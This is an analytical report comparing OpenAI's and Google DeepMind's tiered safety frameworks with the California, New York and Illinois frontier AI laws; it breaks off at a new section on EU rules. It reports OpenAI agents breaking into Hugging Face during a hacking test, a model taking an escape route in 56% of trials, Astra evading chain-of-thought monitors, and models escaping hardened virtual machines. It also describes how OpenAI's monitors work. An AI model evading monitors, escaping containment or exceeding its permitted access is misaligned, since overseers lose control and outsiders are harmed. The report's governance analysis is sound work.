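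Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that in December 2025 the company was planning as though its new models could also be High in cybersecurity. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in this area, again as a precaution.

More than a year after the first designation, OpenAI still applied the High level in biology as a precaution. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra passed the warning score on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge, but two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On one of the three, Astra scored 63% against a warning score of 80%, and OpenAI raised the result to 90% by counting every refusal as a correct answer. The company treats Astra as High but accepts that further laboratory studies could change its mind.

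OpenAI's framework has no rule for doubtful cases as clear as the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. OpenAI promises only to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and leaves the classification to judgement. Classifying a doubtful model as High adds fairly little burden, since the company can reuse most of its safeguards from one release to the next. But if OpenAI classified a model as Critical as a precaution while it had no Critical safeguards, its own table would require it to halt development.

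### August 2026: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI faced that problem on the night of 6 August 2026. Over the previous few days, Astra, a model still in development, had done well enough on internal tests of coding and hacking that the company, after consulting experts, could not rule out that it was Critical in cybersecurity. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been no higher than High. OpenAI published the news the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), with a list of changes:

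- It introduced stricter security for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights.
- It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet these controls.
- It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and alert security staff, who can interrupt it.
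- It expanded its tests of whether the safeguards could withstand attack, and planned further tests with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

OpenAI told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model's development specifically because of hacking risks.

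A security incident, not the threshold, caused part of the delay that summer. Some weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. The pause covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes it to the Hugging Face incident.

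OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, lets readers partly separate the two causes. The company already required monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at least as capable as Sol. After 7 August, it extended that requirement to everything Astra did with tools and applied its strictest security to all Astra work. Some training and testing met the new standard and continued. A "significant number" of workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller runs tested the safeguards.

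In OpenAI's monitoring system, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the model has probably broken through an important security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as running the monitored model, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

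OpenAI concluded on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The news site The Next Web reported this as a rewrite of the company's safety rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The *Financial Times* had just reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

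### How OpenAI settled the classification

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level in any area. OpenAI's standard tests were of limited help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it may have seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

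The most direct evidence came from trials on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra used up to 64 copies of itself as assistants and took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which it did in another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

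An outside evaluation by Irregular, a security company, was more mixed. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, against 34 for Sol, and discovered previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. It is debatable whether this amounts to "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI chose the higher level, which was the right way to err. It could hardly have done so on this evidence under the 2023 wording.

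OpenAI also had to decide whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. This will also prevent some legitimate work on finding flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). To test for a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, the company gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and left a tempting route through the surrounding systems. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried that route in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

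The monitoring evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to commit certain kinds of sabotage. In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system and informed it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. A monitor with access only to the reasoning missed many of the attacks, while one that also saw Astra's actions caught them all. In practice OpenAI monitors both reasoning and actions, so these results weaken its case for the safeguards but don't refute it.

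After the Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The company had already restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, once its new security requirements were in place. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists the model's reduced "monitorability" among the most important facts about the launch.

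### Did the framework tell OpenAI what to do?

In April 2025, AI Lab Watch argued that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical, and that the framework was not much of a commitment because it named no level of assurance. The first claim proved correct. OpenAI had no Critical standard ready when it needed one and wrote new security requirements after the model existed.

OpenAI also did not halt all development of Astra. The framework's table of thresholds requires a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, while the main text requires safeguards during development for any model that has reached Critical or that the company expects to reach it. OpenAI followed the main text, pausing work that did not meet the new controls and continuing the rest. One could defend this by arguing that OpenAI had specified the controls by then, or that it had not yet formally classified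 the model on 7 August. A stricter reader would reply that writing a standard the same week does not satisfy a rule against proceeding without one.

The 2023 framework described a similar scenario, in which staff forecast six months ahead that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity. The company stops training the model until it has safeguards in place, and an outside audit confirms that they work before the model can reach that level. In 2026 OpenAI had only a few days between the test results and its announcement. Irregular and other outside organisations tested Astra before release, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

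The second prediction was too pessimistic about what the company would do. OpenAI publicly placed its flagship model at the level with the heaviest obligations, although it could have argued that the evidence justified a lower one, and it accepted delays and substantial monitoring costs. The threshold clearly influenced OpenAI's decisions, but it is hard to say how much, because the Hugging Face break-in had already given the company strong reasons to improve its security, and it might have taken many of the same steps without any framework.

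The criticism still holds for assurance, though, because nobody outside OpenAI can use the framework to work out whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreaks is good enough for a Critical model, or whether 85% would have been. The commentary also warned that tests of behaviour cannot provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming, since a model could behave well in tests and act differently afterwards. OpenAI's main evidence of Astra's alignment comes from such tests. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the system card acknowledging that finding no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

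OpenAI does not appear to have revised the framework since. In May, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), it still called the existing framework "the foundation" of its approach. It assessed Astra under the April 2025 definitions, so it passed its first Critical model without the update it had expected to make beforehand.

For now, the nearest thing to a Critical standard is the set of measures OpenAI adopted for Astra, which readers have to piece together from the system card and three posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of 28 September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and is still working on a framework to codify these practices. *Securing our frontier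 model training environment*, of 23 October, describes how OpenAI had its strongest models attack its new defences, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out the company's safeguards from research through to release.

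## When does Google DeepMind's framework call for a safety case?

Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and the company wants to release it outside Google. If the model can greatly speed up AI research, the company also requires one before its own staff use the model for high-risk work, such as building internal security systems. Version 3.1 of the framework, which Google DeepMind lists as its newest, introduced the Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026, two months after Anthropic stopped using levels to set requirements for future models.

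### What a safety case adds

Before the first external release of a new frontier model, staff run "early warning evaluations", which test for the dangers the company has identified. They try to give the model the extra software and computing time that people are likely to use with it. For later versions, they first check whether the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk, and repeat the full assessment only if it has.

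Google DeepMind requires only a residual risk assessment at a Tracked level, and staff must add a safety case at a Critical level. For misuse, they may base both on the same considerations, such as the strength of the safeguards and the record of past misuse. At a Critical level, staff therefore don't need a new kind of evidence, a stated degree of confidence or an outside reviewer, but they must connect their evidence into an argument that someone else can check. This is useful because a weak assumption is easy to miss among many test results, but the added requirement is smaller than the names of the levels suggest.

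For misuse, Google DeepMind requires a safety case only for external release, because it considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by insiders. For AI research, it also requires one for high-risk internal use, because large internal deployments can also pose a risk (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Google DeepMind can continue developing a model at any Critical level without a safety case, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards during development once a model is Critical.

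The framework also leaves a gap below the Critical levels. Google DeepMind accepts the risk of a model that has reached no threshold because such a model should be unable to contribute much to significant or severe harm. But the company has set Tracked levels only for weapons and misalignment. In cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, the lowest threshold is Critical, so a model could help cause significant harm without needing a residual risk assessment. The company may add more Tracked levels later.

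### How secure the weights should be

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale for its recommended security levels. The definitions and reasons below are shortened.

| Critical level | Security | Google DeepMind's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging. But the people whom the model would help most are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. |
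| Cybersecurity: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | Well-resourced states might want the model. But automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage, so stricter security is probably not worth its cost to innovation. |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory): changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself in other ways. |
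| Acceleration of AI research: people have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | A thief could move on to still more powerful models. But the speed-up comes from whole systems of models and workflows, so the weights alone are worth less. |
| Automation of AI research: can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful systems, perhaps with catastrophic results. This justifies exceptional security even at a substantial cost to innovation. |

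Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's addition to RAND's scale. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's second level. These may include a dedicated insider-risk team, checks of training data for tampering, and round-the-clock incident response. By contrast, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 is meant to protect against.

The reasoning for cybersecurity is the least convincing. Google DeepMind accepts that states might want such a model, but recommends a security level that does not aim to stop them from stealing it. The recommendation relies on defenders adapting quickly enough after a theft, and the company offers no evidence that they would.

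A model reaches the acceleration threshold only once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially. Google DeepMind might therefore have to write a safety case for high-risk internal use after much of that use has happened, unless an earlier warning prompts it to start sooner.

### Alert thresholds and Tracked levels

Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold slightly below a Critical level. Crossing it indicates that a model may reach the Critical level before the next full assessment. Staff then work out how close the model is to that level and write a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards.

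A Tracked level concerns smaller-scale harm that the model could help cause now, so the company must judge the residual risk acceptable before releasing the model. An alert threshold forecasts a larger danger and adds no condition for release. Both give the company some time to prepare before it needs a safety case.

The company can also update an alert threshold as part of its response plan if staff decide that the risk is acceptable and that the model is still far from the Critical level. This is a sensible response to a false alarm, but outsiders learn little from hearing that a model is below the threshold unless they know where the company has set it.

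### "Significant" and "severe" harm

The weapons domain is the only one in which the Tracked and Critical levels describe the same ability:

| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with low to medium resources | People with low to medium resources |
| Compared with | A world without generative AI | A world without generative AI |
| Result | A material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |

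The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that only the words "significant" and "severe" separate the two, and that Google DeepMind does not explain how these words differ in practice. OpenAI, by contrast, defines "severe" by numbers of casualties and dollars.

The definitions also differ in that the Tracked level refers to the harm an attack could cause, while the Critical level refers to expected harm, which also depends on how likely the attack is. Suppose one model adds a one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 20 people, and another adds a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack that kills 200,000. Each adds two expected deaths. The first looks like a Tracked model. The second could be Critical because the attack would kill so many people, or it could fall short because the expected harm is so small. The framework supports either reading, so the choice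 between a residual risk assessment and a full safety case can depend on how staff interpret the definition. Better data would not settle which reading is right, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes estimates of harm from weapons scenarios as "highly uncertain".

The other Tracked level, for Stealth and Situational Awareness, is vaguer still. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The threshold therefore depends partly on the company's evidence. A team with weak tests can rule out less, so it should place more models above the threshold, but an overconfident team could place the same models below it. According to the commentary, nobody can tell which tests would determine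 whether a model has reached this level, which is arguably the most important Tracked level to get right.

In November 2025, Google used a set of stealth and situational awareness tests to assess Gemini 3 Pro. It argued that a model would need basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Although Google already had these tests, Version 3.1 sets no score that would put a model over the Tracked level.

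Once a model passes the threshold, Google DeepMind reassesses the residual risk periodically and may add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. The company can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make its abilities dangerous. Inclinations are reasonable to consider, but they are harder to test than abilities, particularly in a model that can evade oversight.

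### What can lower the requirements

Other companies' models can make it easier for Google DeepMind to justify releasing a dangerous model. The company measures misuse capabilities against a world without generative AI, so a rival's product cannot change whether a model has reached a threshold. But when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, it may compare the model with what is already public. If a rival offers similar capabilities with few safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model adds little danger. Each of these judgements might be correct, but if every developer reasons this way, the developer with the weakest safeguards sets the standard for all of them.

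The recommended security levels are flexible too. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The company would still need a safety case before publishing the weights of a model at a Critical level, and that case would be difficult to write because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards trained into the model. The company says its recommendations will work only if the whole industry follows them, and it emphasizes this especially for level 4.

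Google DeepMind wants every safeguard to be proportionate to the model's expected impact, "balancing safety with innovation", and acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It could therefore decide that an effective and affordable safeguard is more than the risk justifies.

The company does not say who sits on the "governance function" that makes the final judgement. According to the commentary, the new section on governance does not explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The company aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. But if the governance function has accepted the safety case, the company will presumably regard the risk as mitigated.

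### Which levels Google's models have reached

Google came closest to a Critical level for weapons in 2025, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. At first it could not rule out that the model had reached the level, but after further analysis it concluded that the model had not. When Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a level, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly, which is much like Anthropic's rule. Google's rule appears in its report on Gemini 3 Pro, but version 3.1 of the framework does not include it for the Critical levels.

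Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for weapons, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, even though it was no weaker on the biology tests that Google discusses. It did notably better than Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA, and about as well on troubleshooting virology experiments. Gemini 3 Pro ended up below the threshold partly because Google had revised its framework between the two models, redefining the threshold to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. The change is defensible, as other evidence suggested that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved trained people time and gave novices little help. Google also kept its safeguards in place.

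In cybersecurity, Google's models have met the alert threshold repeatedly, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in Google's original test but solved none of the 13 in a newer set end to end. Google concluded that it had met the alert threshold but not the Critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same result in February 2026, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas. In a model card of 26 August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any Tracked or Critical level.

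Google then launched Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, at first only to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). These vetted defenders received it without the usual guardrails, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). In a launch like this, the narrow release lowers the risk and the missing guardrails raise it, but the framework doesn't assign weights to these factors.

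Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's weapons capabilities separately against the Tracked and Critical levels. It also finds that AI is automating parts of AI research, with people still involved, but is not significantly accelerating the research process as a whole. If that is right, Argon had not reached the Critical level for acceleration, which requires a substantial increase in the pace of progress.

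Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, four weeks after Argon. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) describes the model's cybersecurity capabilities as state of the art. Cybersecurity has no Tracked level, so a model that improves in this area goes directly from an alert, which adds no condition for release, to needing a safety case.

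## What must a developer do after crossing a single legal threshold?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law for developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework, and from 2028 Illinois will require them to hire an outside auditor. None of the three laws adds a duty when a model becomes more dangerous or requires a developer to show that a model is safe enough to release.

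### The compute and revenue tests

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, in a milder version that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and most of it also takes effect on 1 January 2027.

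The three laws share two tests, almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations and a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains one. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold. In California and New York, a developer qualifies as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so the law can apply before anyone can test the finished model.

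The second test is revenue. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a big company from avoiding the heavier duties by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and little revenue has only the lighter duties, no matter how capable its model is.

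So each law creates two classes of developer, and neither test depends on what the model can do. Suppose the company behind Heron, the invented model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, had $400 million in revenue last year and so has the lighter duties. If its revenue rises to $600 million this year, it will have the heavier duties next year, although Heron has not changed. If its revenue stays the same but its next model gives volunteers three times as much uplift in the biology trial, the company's duties will not change.

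The same is true of real models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol no higher than High in cybersecurity and rated Astra Critical. If both took more than 10^26 operations to train, SB 53 gave the company the same duties for each. California's legislature wrote that safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this appears in the findings that introduce the law, and none of the duties includes a requirement for proportional care.

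### The duty bundles

The table compares the main duties. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Who has it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, unless stated below |
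| Transparency report when releasing a model | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of determining or reasonably believing that it happened | Within 72 hours of having enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers | Yes | No | Yes |
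| Published framework, which the developer must follow | Large only | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Large only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Registration with the state | Large only | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Large only | No | No | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | Large only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

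A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it handles ten subjects, including how it sets its own capability thresholds, reviews safeguards before release, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, and manages risk from its own staff's use of its models. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. No state has to approve the change, so a company could loosen its framework, release a model under the new terms, and publish its justification a few weeks later.

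The basic transparency report contains the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A smaller frontier developer could fit this on one page and need not discuss the model's dangers. A large one must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can include all of this in the system card it would probably have published anyway.

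**Incident reports.** The deadlines are short, but the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

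A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

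Under these definitions, if a break-in like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face hurts nobody and causes far less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if it meets the test for deception. The first version of the RAISE Act was broader. According to the National Law Review, its list of safety incidents included the theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of technical controls, and unauthorized use. The narrower list is a loss because those are the events a regulator could learn from before a disaster.

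When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to silence or punish employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed the same danger would have to rely on general employment law. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

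**Registration.** In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer must file a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, and pay a share of the state's administrative costs, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This requirement resembles a licence, but neither law lets the state refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). New York's regulator can also write rules, and may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the statute lists.

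An auditor under the Illinois law must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency rules, and on the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

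This is a compliance audit, in which the auditor must check whether the developer followed its own framework, as the law requires, but does not have to decide whether the framework is strict enough or the remaining risk acceptable. In the terms of Brundage and colleagues, the law raises the level of assurance without raising the standard the auditor applies. Illinois has still gone further than California. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but amendments removed that requirement and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

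**Fines.** Only the attorney general can sue for the main fines, and only large frontier developers have to pay them. A smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine for it under any of the three statutes. For the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so the publicity of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

### How many models and companies the laws cover

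No state has yet published a count, so any figure has to come from forecasts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models above 10^26 operations at two in April 2025. The following month, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, projected about 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a slow scenario and about 80 in a fast one.

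A reasonable guess for the current number of models is therefore about 30, with a wide margin of error. The laws could apply more often than that, because Epoch AI counts a model and its later variants once, while a developer must publish a new transparency report for every substantially modified version. The projection also leaves out unannounced models, some of which developers may already be using internally.

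If each developer has trained two to five of these models, 30 models would mean only 6 to 15 companies. METR's count of twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025 falls within that range, though some of them may not train models this large. Most of the developers probably have the heavier duties as well, since few companies can afford such a training run without large revenues or a rich parent company, so the lighter class may have only a handful of members.

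Better figures should arrive soon, because large frontier developers must register in New York by 1 January 2027 and the state must publish a list of those that have. The list will not be complete, because the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

### Unreasonable risk or disclosure

Legislators in California and New York first tried to attach a much heavier duty to a similar threshold. California's *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used the test of whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have protected employees who reported such a risk to the state, and would have created a Board of Frontier Models to help approve updates to the definition of a covered model.

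New York's legislature used the same test in the first version of the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, this version would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to JD Supra, it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million.

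Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The changes removed the ban on deployment and cut the fines by 90%.

The two kinds of law differ most in what a developer must be able to prove. Under a test of unreasonable risk, a developer needs a defensible answer to whether the model is safe enough, which in practice means something like a safety case. The developer would judge the model's safety first, and a court would judge it again if the attorney general sued, perhaps after people had been hurt.

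Under the laws now in force or about to be, a developer has to be able to show three much narrower things: that it published the required documents, that it did not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, and that it followed its own framework. A false statement, including one about a model's danger, is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The developer shows these things mainly to the public, which can read the documents but cannot compel the developer to do anything. State agencies receive the incident reports and the summaries about internal use, and keep them confidential. In Illinois, the auditor will also check compliance.

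Heron's trial showed 20 points of uplift, but that estimate was very uncertain. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the company would have had to decide whether releasing Heron on that evidence was reasonable, and be ready to defend the decision. Under the amended version, it can publish a summary of the trial and release the model if its framework permits this. The attorney general could object if the company had falsely reported 5 points or skipped a safeguard that its framework required, but could not object that 20 points was too many.

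That makes the company's own framework the most important legal text. The company now faces a fine if it breaks a promise in the framework that used to be voluntary. This is a significant change for the tiered frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

A test of unreasonable risk uses a single threshold, but its requirements rise with danger, because a more capable model needs better safeguards before the risk of releasing it is reasonable. The requirements in the enacted laws don't rise this way because of the duties legislators chose, and a legislature could change those duties without adding a second threshold. The drawback would be the uncertainty that Hochul complained about, since "unreasonable" has no numerical definition and a company might learn what it meant only when it lost in court.

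### The case for one line, and the case against

A single numerical threshold lets most companies easily tell that the law does not apply to them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that thresholds help keep policy proportional and narrow. A university laboratory or a company that builds a product on someone else's model will almost never come near 10^26 operations. Under a law based on capability, a developer would have to do some kind of testing to find out whether it was covered, and the tests would be least useful to the developers who had the most trouble paying for them.

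The costs for covered companies are also modest. All three laws accept system cards as transparency reports, and the California and New York legislatures both found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Since the definitions match, one framework can cover all three states with small changes. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for keeping the definitions consistent and warns that the burden will grow if five or ten more states write their own. Its example is a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover anyone who spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

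These are good arguments for having a legal threshold and for using the same one everywhere, but they are weaker arguments for basing it on compute, which both *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *The California Report* recommend mainly as a first filter.

A compute threshold can miss distilled models. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get similar capabilities with much less computation. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled copies of frontier models if the copies cost more than $5 million to make. The enacted laws have no such clause. A company that trained the large model is still a frontier developer. But if the copy's own training took fewer than 10^26 operations, the copy is apparently not a frontier model and would need no transparency report.

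The promise that the law will affect only a few companies may not hold either. Epoch AI's median projection is that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 by the start of 2030. The group concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. California has prepared for the second option. Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions so that they apply to models and developers "at the frontier". According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The legislature decides whether to act on the recommendations.

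Raising the threshold would keep the group small, but it would track the newest models rather than the dangerous ones. If 10^26 operations are enough to produce a model that can help with a biological attack, they will still be enough in 2030, when many more companies can afford them. California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need another law.

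The exact position of the legal threshold matters little for the leading developers, because their main models are likely to be well past it. It matters more that their duties don't increase as models become more dangerous. The same duty can still produce more information about a more dangerous model. An honest summary of Astra's risk assessment, for example, has to report that Astra reached the Critical level, which is useful to the public and to other legislators. But however alarming the summary is, SB 53 gives California no power to delay the release because of it.

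## What happens when the law tells developers to define their own tiers?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each use a single trigger to decide which developers to regulate, then require those developers to set their own capability thresholds, so companies write part of the rules that bind them. The three states let companies choose almost freely where to set their thresholds and what they must do when a model crosses one. The EU's code of practice sets conditions that the tiers must meet, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to act against a company that manages its risks badly.

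### How a model comes under the EU rules

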